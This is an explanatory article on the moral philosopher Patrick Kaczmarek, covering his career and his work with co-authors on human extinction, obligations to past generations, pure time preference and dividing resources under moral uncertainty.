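# Patrick Kaczmarek: career and moral philosophy

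## Who is Patrick Kaczmarek, and what has he worked on?

Patrick Kaczmarek is a moral philosopher who works mainly on population ethics and moral uncertainty. Population ethics is the study of choices that affect how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. One of its questions is whether it would be wrong to let humanity die out. Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is correct, rather than being unsure about the facts. For example, a doctor might know exactly what a drug will do, but not whether a patient's wishes outweigh the patient's health. Kaczmarek writes mostly with co-authors, and outside academia he advises philanthropists.

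### Career

The University of Glasgow awarded Kaczmarek a doctorate in 2018 for *A fairness-based astronomical waste argument*, a thesis in population ethics supervised by Ben Colburn and Campbell Brown. The doctorate is the only degree his Cambridge profiles mention, and no record has turned up of him holding a post at Glasgow before or after it.

Kaczmarek visited the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, before November 2016, when his first journal article, *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up…* (2017), went online. The article's acknowledgements thank the institute for hosting him. An undated profile at Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, *Patrick Kaczmarek*, gives his position there as Visiting Researcher. It also mentions a stay at the University of Pittsburgh as a Visiting Scholar, without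 dates, and says that he supervises students for the University of Stirling on the ethics of war.

His main academic affiliation since then has been the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. He lists it on papers from 2019, 2020 and 2024. His rank there and the dates of any appointment are unconfirmed. CSER's undated profile of him mentions only his research interests and that "his day job is advising major philanthropists."

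It is less clear who employs him in that job. His 2020 paper lists a contact address at Effective Giving. Leo's *Effective Giving (organization)*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the organization as an Amsterdam non-profit that helps donors give based on evidence. The address shows that he had a link to it around 2020, but not what he did there or whether he still does it.

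Kaczmarek also has no confirmed connection with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford institute that worked on many of the same questions from 2018 until it closed at the end of July 2025. He does not appear in the September 2025 version of GPI's *Our team* page, which covers staff, affiliates and scholars. The publication list in GPI's *History of GPI* includes outside authors who contributed to the institute's working papers, but nothing by him. A short visit is still possible, since GPI reported hosting fourteen early-career researchers and ten more-senior visitors in a single year. He certainly knew people there. Hilary Greaves, its director from 2017 to 2022, raised an objection that he answers in the 2017 article, and a later paper thanks Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher at the institute.

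### Collaborators and publications

S. J. Beard, who signed earlier papers as Simon Beard, is Kaczmarek's most frequent co-author. Beard has a philosophy doctorate from the London School of Economics and is a research affiliate at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*. Harry R. Lloyd has also written on moral status, gentrification and whether nearness in time strengthens our duties; an undated PhilPeople profile lists him as a doctoral student at Yale. Michael Plant, a philosopher, founded the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they add to people's happiness. Tim Campbell, a population ethicist, has drafted a paper on procreation with Kaczmarek and co-edited a volume on Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who shaped modern population ethics.

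Kaczmarek's main writings, in order of date where they have one, are these:

- 2017: the article on rule-consequentialism, by Kaczmarek alone, in *Utilitas*, volume 29, issue 2, pages 239–249.
- 2018: the Glasgow thesis.
- 2019: *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, with Beard, in *Argumenta*.
- 2020: Kaczmarek and Beard, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, in *Utilitas*, volume 32, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. They argue that causing extinction would wrong the people who made sacrifices for posterity.
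- 2022: Beard and Kaczmarek, *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, a chapter in *Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit* (Oxford University Press).
- 2024: Beard and Kaczmarek, *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, in *The Monist*. This is a defence of giving future well-being less weight.
- Accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*: Kaczmarek and Lloyd, *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, on whether a morally uncertain person may do less than the best.
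- Manuscript, 2023: *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, with Lloyd and Plant, on how such a person should divide money between causes.
- Manuscript, undated: *Does the Asymmetry Condemn Selfless Parents?*, with Campbell.

"Theory X", in the 2022 chapter, is Parfit's name for a theory of population ethics that avoids the field's known paradoxes. He looked for such a theory but never announced that he had found it. The best known of the paradoxes is the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Several philosophers have concluded that the search is hopeless, because they can prove that small sets of attractive principles contradict one another. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Parfit supplied all the parts of the theory, and that the remaining work is to put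 them together and apply them to extinction, catastrophic risk and global poverty. According to the summary on PhilPeople, Beard's doctoral thesis, which predates the collaboration, defended the possibility of a coherent population ethics against the impossibility proofs by attacking their assumptions about welfare and personal identity.

### The early work on the long-term future

The thesis and the 2017 article both start from Bostrom's 2003 argument in "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom argues that if humanity survives and spreads, an astronomical number of people could live good lives, so anything that shrinks that future loses an astronomical amount of value. The usual form of the argument depends on adding up lives, so anyone who doubts that more happy people make the world better can dismiss it.

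In the thesis, Kaczmarek looked for a version that rests on fairness. He started from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's Competing Claims View, on which we should decide between policies by weighing the claims of the individuals they affect. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. The view is awkward to apply when the policies also determine who will exist, and for such cases Kaczmarek added another consideration of fairness, which he called "worthwhileness". He then argued that the resulting view fits averagism, the theory that a population is better the higher its average well-being.

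The second half of the thesis runs a toy model of development policy. One of the model's options relies on an intuition associated with the philosopher John Broome, that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. This intuition is notoriously hard to fit into a consistent theory, but Kaczmarek claimed to have found at least one that respects it. On what he called conservative assumptions, the model favoured guarding against a "broken world" and, "to some extent", prolonging humanity's existence. A "broken world" is the philosopher Tim Mulgan's term for a future in which resources no longer cover everyone's basic needs and each generation is worse off than the last. The support for prolonging humanity's existence is weaker than the overwhelming case for survival under the adding-up version, because averagism places no value on numbers as such.

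Kaczmarek's later work is much less favourable to averagism. Averagism implies that making the only person in one world slightly happier is worth exactly as much as making each of a hundred billion people in another world happier by the same amount. Kaczmarek and Lloyd write that this strikes many people as "absolutely absurd". It is hard to tell from a jointly written paper whether he gave up the thesis's position or only the theory of value he favoured there, but he has not built on averagism in the papers since.

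The 2017 article challenges the philosopher Brad Hooker's version of rule-consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. One of Hooker's rules tells people to prevent disasters, which seems ruinously demanding in a world full of them. Hooker replies that the effort of teaching a rule to everybody counts against it. He argues that a rule requiring enormous sacrifices would take too much effort to instil, so the best rule requires less.

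Kaczmarek argues that the reply fails for existential risk. If humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives of normal length, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.00001 gains at least 100 billion lives in expectation (10^16 × 0.00001). No plausible burden of teaching the rule outweighs a benefit that large, so this burden no longer limits how much the rule can demand.

He does not conclude that rule-consequentialism asks too much, because he distinguishes direct from indirect means of reducing risk. Sending United Nations inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites directly reduces the risk of nuclear war but does little else, whereas feeding and clothing the poorest Iranians helps them immediately and may also reduce the risk indirectly by steadying the region. If ending lasting harms such as hunger improves humanity's chances in this way, obeying the rule also makes the population better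 off in the meantime. He also responds to the worry that working out these indirect effects would make the rule too complicated to learn. Institutions would do the calculating, he argues, and individuals would need only a general disposition to keep the risk low.

Greaves objected that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. Kaczmarek replied with Bostrom's distinction between risks that grow with the time we are exposed to them and risks that depend on how well we get through a transition. Crossing a minefield is a risk of the second kind, since running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Kaczmarek thought the same was true of a new technology, and that a world without hunger would handle the transition better. His reply addresses the timing but relies on an empirical guess about how ending hunger would affect humanity's resilience. In the same footnote he concedes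 that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular interventions will shape the far future. That concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because the indirect route is itself a claim about far-future effects.

In another footnote, Kaczmarek sets aside readers who accept the Procreative Asymmetry, the view that a life's misery is a moral reason not to create it but a life's happiness is no reason to create it. He wrote that he found "no purchase" in the idea, though he offered its supporters a reworded argument about a broken world instead of extinction. The manuscript with Campbell returns to the asymmetry, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite it among theories on which a reason can help make an act permissible without doing as much to make it obligatory.

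### Choosing under moral uncertainty

A moral theory is a general account of what people ought to do and why. According to utilitarianism, people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being. Under common-sense morality, they may keep much of what they have even when strangers need it more. Few people are certain of any moral theory, and philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone might have a credence of 0.7 in common-sense morality and 0.3 in utilitarianism.

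The standard method for handling such a split comes from decisions under factual uncertainty, which Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate with a well-known example. A hundred miners are all in one of two shafts, and water is rising. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, and blocking the other kills them all. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves 50 on average, while blocking neither is certain to save 90. Almost everyone agrees that one should block neither, even though one can be sure that another option would turn out better.

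William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord hold that moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment. Their rule, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), uses an option's choiceworthiness, which is the overall strength of one's reasons for choosing it according to a given moral theory. One multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, then adds up the results. The option with the highest total is "appropriate", meaning that a person should choose it given her moral uncertainty. "Permissible" instead describes what a particular theory allows.

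Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate the rule with a choice between three options, for someone who has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories:

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.5) | Theory 2 (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

MEC picks B, by an expected score of 90 to 50. Yet B is certainly not the best option, since Theory 1 ranks A above it and Theory 2 ranks C above it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find the verdict plausible because B is sure to be nearly as good as the best option. The verdict is also fairly stable. A's expected score is 100 times the credence in Theory 1, so A overtakes B only when that credence passes 0.9, and the same goes for C and Theory 2. If people simply followed the theory they found most likely, they would switch to A at a credence of 0.51, despite a 49% chance that A is worthless.

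None of this makes Kaczmarek a straightforward supporter of MEC. He and Lloyd revise the rule in their paper, and in their manuscript with Plant they criticize the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, which is one of the main arguments for MEC. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that there is any special rule for people who are morally uncertain. They think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, even if she is unsure which one that is.

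Calculating expected scores from the table also requires 100 points on Theory 1 to be worth as much as 100 points on Theory 2. It is much less obvious that two moral theories share a common unit than that lives saved in a mine do, and several critics of MEC think that many pairs of theories share no scale. Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that people make such comparisons all the time, such as when they say that killing animals is a far graver wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they do not. But they accept that without a common scale, the expected scores are undefined and MEC gives no answer.

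## What do he and S. J. Beard say we owe to past and future people?

Derek Parfit imagined that everyone alive could live for a thousand years, but only if they gave up having children. If everyone accepts, humanity ends when the last of them dies. Many people feel this would be wrong, but it is hard to say whom it would wrong, because the people who chose got what they wanted and the people who might have come later never exist. The choice looks blameless if an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist, a view Parfit called the No Complainants Claim.

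### Claims of people who might never exist

The view comes naturally to contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in judging acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person may reject a principle because of what it would do to her, but not because it would leave the world with less value overall. Contractualists also consider each person's objection separately, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one.

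Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, concluded that contractualists can object to extinction only because of the suffering, death and psychological trauma it would bring. They can't object on behalf of people who would never be born, she argued, because if we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, that person never exists to bear any burden, so we owe nobody a justification.

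One reply is that never existing is as bad for a person as living a life of zero value. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reject this view because it would paralyse us. Almost every principle affects who comes into existence, so somebody could always reject it.

Beard and Kaczmarek's own reply borrows an idea from a paper by Parfit published after his death. Being brought into existence with a good life is good for a person, even though it is not better for her than never existing. They argue that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens, so a principle that lets us withhold this "existential benefit" neglects an interest. If the person never exists, the neglected interest is the one she has in the other possible outcome, where she exists and is glad to be alive.

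Finneron-Burns also argued that existence is not an interest, only a precondition for having interests. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that we would wrong someone by creating her for a life of misery, so being created can affect a person's interests. But the miserable person exists and can complain, whereas nobody exists to complain when we decline to create a happy one. The comparison supports the idea that existence can be good or bad for someone, but it gives a contractualist much less reason to accept that we wrong people by not creating them.

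Another problem is that if missing out on a whole life counts as a serious objection, it could outweigh almost any burden on the living. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that contractualists could give priority to comparative benefits, which make someone better off than she would otherwise have been, but the priority would have to be very strong to prevent paralysis. Even without it, the argument does not settle Parfit's case. If we compare objections one at a time, the living person's is stronger, because a ban on the thousand-year life would take more than nine hundred years from each living person, while without a ban each possible child would miss perhaps eighty.

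In the 2019 paper, Beard and Kaczmarek also criticize Johann Frick, who defends Broome's intuition that adding people is neutral in itself. Frick draws on Broome's observation that when we value the lives that safer roads save, we ignore the well-being of all their descendants, although it is far larger. Beard and Kaczmarek think we ignore it because we have no idea how those lives will go. When we do know something, as with genetic screening, we count the effects on people not yet born. They add that Frick's intuition covers only good lives. Some of the descendants will have miserable lives, and if only those counted, adding a population just like ours would make the world worse.

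Kaczmarek and Beard concede that nothing in their paper could force a contractualist to change her mind. They claim only that contractualism leaves the question open.

Their 2022 chapter on Theory X asks which outcomes are better, instead of which principles people could reject. Beard and Kaczmarek build the theory from three of Parfit's principles:

- The Simple View: every life worth living adds value, however many such lives there already are.
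- The Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle: an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more.
- The Imprecise Lexical View: enough lives of very high quality are better than any number of much poorer ones, though many comparisons between outcomes can only be rough.

The last of these blocks the Repugnant Conclusion and also affects what the theory implies about extinction. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Theory X implies the same, provided the survivors eventually recover. If all their descendants would have lives barely worth living, the difference between peace and the first war is greater,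 because that war destroys the art, science and deep relationships that Parfit called the best things in life. Beard and Kaczmarek call such a loss a "P-catastrophe", after "perfectionist value", and think we neglect the risk of one.

The theory is less helpful when the stakes are more ordinary. Suppose we must choose between some number of people at well-being level 100 and twice as many at level 75. Each person is better off in the first outcome, but the second contains more well-being in total. Parfit gave no rate for trading one against the other, and suspected that no precise rate exists.

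### Debts to earlier generations

Another way to answer the No Complainants Claim is to argue that extinction would wrong people who have already died. Finneron-Burns's version of the claim is compatible with this, since she allows that we can wrong people who used to exist. Kaczmarek and Beard argued in 2020 that extinction would wrong the forebears who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

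Their main example is Liver Transplant. Jeff, through no fault of his own, needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff has been foolish, but he also seems to have wronged Michael.

Kaczmarek and Beard generalise this into what they call the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that duty does not require, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary fails to promote that good, he wrongs the benefactor. Humanity is in Jeff's position. If we end the species, much of the good that earlier people made possible will never come about.

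The account can allow for bad luck, because the wrong lies in failing to promote the good. If a bus had killed Jeff on his way home from hospital, Michael's sacrifice would have achieved just as little, but Jeff would have done nothing wrong. Similarly, we would not wrong our ancestors if humanity were wiped out by an asteroid that nobody could have stopped.

Our ancestors' intentions pose a harder problem, because many people who suffered in the past were not thinking of posterity, and some would have hated the society that benefited. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, their later reply to Finneron-Burns, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that a benefactor relies on us to respond to moral reasons and not to her wishes, so we need not carry out our ancestors' bigoted plans. But the account still covers only people who sacrificed for some greater good to others, so a man who died defending his own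 farm has no complaint under it.

The 2020 paper limits these obligations in two ways. Nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than she accepted herself, and obligations to the past should broadly fit our long-term interests and our conception of a good life. These limits help answer another possible objection, that the account invites extortion because anyone could put us in debt by making a sacrifice we never asked for.

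Kaczmarek and Beard call a unanimous decision to cause extinction "heinous", but by their own first limit, our forebears could not oblige us to refuse the version that started the discussion, in which we each live a thousand years. A soldier who died at twenty gave up perhaps sixty years of life, whereas each of us would give up more than nine hundred by refusing. Their account has more force when survival would require little sacrifice from us.

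In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns criticised the argument as ambiguous about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a sacrifice only has to do enough good to be worthwhile, many of our ancestors' sacrifices may already have done so. She also argued that squandering a gift does not betray the giver's trust, because trust requires an agreement. If she gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund, and they renovate their kitchen instead, they have not betrayed her.

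Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray her trust but have an adequate justification, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, with no threshold it must reach, and that one that has already done much good can do more. Whether we have an obligation depends on how much difference we could make to the sacrifice's worth, how much we would have to give up, and how well the burden fits with those we would be willing to take on anyway.

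This answers the worry about a cut-off, but it implies that we wrong our benefactors slightly nearly all the time, because almost any sacrifice could have done more good than it did. Kaczmarek and Beard do not say how to weigh the three factors, so it is hard to tell when a slight wrong becomes a serious one. Their answer about trust is weaker. They now say the wrong lies in ignoring the reasons that a sacrifice creates, but part of the dispute is whether an unrequested sacrifice creates such reasons. Liver Transplant does not settle this, because Jeff presumably agreed to the operation, whereas we did not agree to our ancestors' sacrifices before they made them.

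The other criticism is that the argument assumes without support that existential benefits exist and matter. Kaczmarek and Beard admit they assume that a good life benefits the person brought into existence to live it. But they do not claim that we have a duty to create people for their own sake. Future lives enter the argument only because they make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and the people with a complaint are those who died.

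They also defend the assumption by pointing to our gratitude to people such as Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm and helped to avert a nuclear war. If the war had happened, many of us would never have been born, so Petrov did not make us better off than we would have been. Our gratitude makes sense if he still did something good for us. This part of the reply succeeds. Someone can accept both existential benefits and the No Complainants Claim. The argument will not persuade people who think that something can be good for a person only if it is better for her, but Kaczmarek and Beard acknowledge this and expect few people to hold that view.

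The exchange also led them to think their original account was too narrow. If Michael had given up ten years to give Jeff only five, Jeff would still seem to wrong him by drinking himself to death. Their account would not cover this case, because Michael could not have expected a greater good. They suggest requiring only "some" good, but warn that this may cause other complications.

Finneron-Burns's 2024 paper *'Humanity'*, on what should count as humanity's survival, cites the 2020 argument in passing and does not discuss the reply. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, shares a phrase with Kaczmarek and Beard but makes a different argument, that extinction would be bad because it would cut off valuable projects that have a goal, such as the scientific effort to understand nature. On his view, this would be a loss even if nobody had sacrificed anything for those projects, and he says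 he is sceptical of appeals to debts to the dead. Later discussion has focused on Knutzen, with Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, criticising his account of what makes humanity's future meaningful. No direct response to Kaczmarek and Beard from 2025 or 2026 has turned up.

### Giving less weight to later well-being

If we do have reason to care about future people, we still need to know how much their well-being should weigh against our own. Economists often use a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. The standard formula goes back to Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928:

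r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and g is the rate at which consumption grows. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If g is 2% and η is 1, the product ηg is 2%, which accounts for an extra dollar doing less for a richer person. δ (delta) is the pure time preference, which gives less weight to well-being itself because it comes later. Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible", and most moral philosophers who write about discounting have agreed.

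In their 2024 paper, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that time gives us reasons to care more about some people than others, and they discuss four of these reasons. They do not think that a person's well-being is worth less because of when she lives. They compare this to how a parent can care more about her own child without believing that the child's well-being is worth more than a stranger's.

The first is equality. Later people will probably be richer than us, so it may be unfair to ask us to make sacrifices for them. Economists usually put this concern into η, but Beard and Kaczmarek move it to δ because they regard η as an empirical fact about how much people gain from consumption. Parfit had objected that some future people will be badly off. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that rich people living at that time will be better placed than we are to help them, just as today's billionaires can help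 today's poor more easily than wealthy Victorians could have.

Another reason is that we have special duties to people close to us, and such relationships weaken over time. Andreas Mogensen has suggested that a whole generation might care more about its children's generation than about more distant descendants. He also noted that this idea is limited because it depends on distance in the family tree rather than time.

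Later people may also never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year solely to allow for the risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving for 100 years (0.999^100) and a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 (0.999^1000). Even critics of pure time preference can accept this discount, since it only adjusts a benefit for the chance that nobody will be there to receive it. The rate should include only the background risk, because any change an action makes to the risk of extinction is one of the effects we are trying to evaluate.

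The most original reason is that causation runs only from earlier to later. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can crawl through only from A to B. If every able miner cared equally about everybody, the injured in B would receive more care in total, because they could get help from both shafts. So the able miners in A should favour the injured in A. People alive now are like the miners in A, because nobody in the future can come back to help them.

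Beard and Kaczmarek think that all four reasons come down to this difference in position. Earlier people can affect more of space and time, while later people depend on more of it. They use the difference to divide burdens as well as care. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that has a cost for the first generation and pays a small return to every later one. If later generations' welfare counted as much as the first's, almost any sacrifice by the first would be justified, which he called an "incredible and unacceptable strain". Beard and Kaczmarek agree that being well placed to help should not leave one generation with most of the work. They propose that present people need bear a cost only if the benefits grow faster than the long-term interest rate. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away would have to be about 19 times as large as the cost. But the interest rate is an odd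 test of fairness between generations, because it reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow now, and future people have no say in it.

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do, generally reject any pure time preference beyond the risk of extinction. They argue that a death is equally bad whenever it happens. At a constant rate of 1% a year, one death today would count for as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Beard and Kaczmarek can agree that the deaths are equally bad and still say that we have less reason to prevent the later ones. But their reasons do not support a constant rate. We are hardly more closely related to people living in a thousand years than to people living in two thousand, so if our concern depends on relatedness, it should fall for a few generations and then level off.

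Beard and Kaczmarek say that a pure time preference would weaken the case for preventing extinction only by a "relatively small and unimportant" amount, but this depends greatly on how our concern declines over time. In Kaczmarek's 2017 article, cutting the risk by 0.00001 saves 100 billion lives in expectation. If we discount at 1% a year and the population stays at eight billion, with people living for eighty years, the entire future is worth about as much as 100 years at today's level, or ten billion lives. The same cut in risk is then worth 100,000 lives, which makes the case a million times weaker. If our concern instead falls to a tenth and stays there, the cut is still worth ten billion lives. Beard and Kaczmarek do not say which kind of decline they have in mind.

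They also claim that discounting makes survival more important relative to maximising future well-being. This is true in the sense that small improvements to the far future stop being worth a large sacrifice today, while survival may still be worth one. They also hope that discounting will count against a "headlong rush towards technological maturity", but a constant rate favours rushing. Suppose that most of the future's value lies after some technological transition. At 1% a year, arriving a year sooner raises that value by 1%, so it could be worth accepting almost one extra percentage point of extinction risk. With no discounting and a billion years ahead, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total, so safety matters far more. Bostrom likewise concluded in "Astronomical Waste" that someone who wants to maximise future well-being should put safety before speed.

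Their argument about the miners better supports the conclusion they want. By that argument, we should care less about later people because others will be able to help them. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they have no answer yet for cases in which we know that those others will not help. Only people alive now can prevent extinction in our own lifetimes, so this reason for caring less about later people does not apply there.

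## How should someone torn between moral theories divide their resources?

Jane is giving away her fortune. On one moral theory she finds plausible, she ought to buy deworming pills for children far away, and on another she ought to support her local soup kitchens. She doesn't know which theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) think she should split the money according to her credence in each theory. If she is 60% confident in the first theory and 40% in the second, deworming gets 60% of the money and soup kitchens get 40%. On this view, which they call Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

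The paper had been a manuscript since 2023 and came out in the journal *Ergo* in August 2025. It lists Kaczmarek's affiliation as the Centre for Ethics, Philosophy and Public Affairs at the University of St Andrews. No published reply has turned up.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think some philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way. Their example is Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025). It practises "worldview diversification", dividing money among several broad sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. Its undated explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological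 progress, and one that extends moral concern to animals. The organisation generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, but has no precise formula.

Worldview diversification only loosely resembles Proportionality, because a worldview mixes moral claims with factual ones and some of the reasons for diversifying have nothing to do with moral uncertainty. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when he helped run the organisation, Karnofsky relied partly on diminishing returns. He guessed that in some causes ten times as much money would do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one looks five times as good as each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one then achieves 10 units of good (2 × 5), while spreading it evenly achieves 14 (5 + 9). A funder who only wanted to maximise expected value would therefore diversify too.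 *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) recommends that such a funder estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and move money until an extra dollar does equal good in each, which requires a common scale. Coefficient Giving now argues for diversification mainly on the grounds that worldviews may not share a common scale, which is much closer to the philosophers' own reasoning.

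### Where splitting fails

Jane's case suits Proportionality unusually well because money can be divided and the two charities do not interfere with each other. But some choices are all-or-nothing. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in a theory that forbids it. You can't divide your action between pushing him and not pushing him, so Proportionality doesn't determine what you should do.

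In other cases splitting is possible but disastrous. Mining Safari is a variation on the flooded mine, with ten giraffes in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, and partly blocking both kills everything. You are torn equally between Peter Singer's view, on which all these animals have the same moral status, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the options like this:

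| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Six giraffes and twelve canaries should score 18 and 9, not 16 and 8, but the error does not affect the argument. If you treat your bricks as the resource, Proportionality requires sending half to each shaft, which both views rank last.

Splitting can also waste money. In Procreation, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. According to the first theory, she should fund a fertility programme, and according to the second, a contraception programme. If she splits the money, the extra births and the prevented births cancel out, and the result is no better than doing nothing on either theory. Malaria nets, however, would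 do some good on both. Two people who each held one of these theories would agree to fund the nets, and Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that one person torn between the theories should act as if her theories had struck such a deal.

### Averaging as the alternative

MEC, which averages the theories' scores by credence, handles cases like the flooded mine well, but it hardly ever recommends a proportional split. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, Kaczmarek and colleagues calculate the expected score as:

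0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Every extra dollar for deworming raises the total, so under MEC she should give it everything, which scores 340 against 308 for the 60–40 split. The recommendation would be the same if her credence were only 51%.

MEC's defenders rely on the analogy with factual uncertainty, and Kaczmarek and colleagues have three doubts about it. First, moral theories may have no shared unit. Absolutist deontology only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and it is hard to see how one scale could measure both. Second, they find it more attractive to look for the best compromise between moral theories than for the best gamble on them. MacAskill, a leading defender of MEC, has himself compared moral uncertainty to finding a compromise among people with different preferences. Third, MEC rules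 out Jane's proportional split.

Only the point about units should worry someone who doesn't already share their intuitions, and they claim only that the case for MEC is still open. Lloyd made another argument in a 2022 working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Someone who bets repeatedly on dice can expect good and bad luck to even out, but Lloyd pointed out that moral mistakes don't, because a theory that is wrong about killing today will be wrong about it tomorrow. MEC's defenders could answer that we also average in one-off decisions, where luck can't even out.

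Lloyd also asked whether the proportional intuition might reflect the same apparent bias that leads many investors to spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. Such an investor, offered four bond funds and one stock fund, puts four-fifths into bonds. Lloyd answered that his intuition about the moral case survives reflection far better, but this will reassure only people who find the same is true of their own intuition.

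### Bargaining between theories

The bargaining approach predates the joint paper. In *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied John Nash's theory of bargaining to moral uncertainty, an idea they credit to Cotton-Barratt. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) then described an informal "moral marketplace" in which each theory receives a share of a person's money and time. Lloyd's paper of the same year added ownership rights, contracts and a lottery for all-or-nothing choices. Kaczmarek commented on Plant's draft before the three wrote the joint paper, and nothing shows which parts of it are his.

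In their Moral Marketplace Theory (MMT), each theory in which Jane has some credence has a representative, who wants whatever that theory ranks highest. Each representative owns a share of Jane's resources equal to Jane's credence in the theory, and she may spend it as she likes or make contracts with the other representatives. If they reach no deal, each spends her own share, an outcome called the disagreement point. In the case of deworming and soup kitchens, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane's resources are split in proportion to her credences.

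In Procreation, both representatives can gain from a deal, and MMT needs a rule for choosing one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which for two theories is the option a that maximises:

(CW1(a) − CW1(d)) × (CW2(a) − CW2(d))

CW1 and CW2 are the choiceworthiness scores on the two theories, and d is the disagreement point. Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

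- Scale invariance: changing the units of one bargainer's scores does not change the deal.
- Pareto optimality: no other available deal would be better for one bargainer and at least as good for everyone else.
- Symmetry: bargainers with the same scores and the same disagreement point do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference.

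The rule favours balanced deals. If each side gains 4 points, the product is 16, while gains of 2 and 6 give only 12. Switching from the first deal to the second halves one side's gain and raises the other's by only half. This is true whatever units each side uses, so 4 points on one theory need not matter as much as 4 points on the other.

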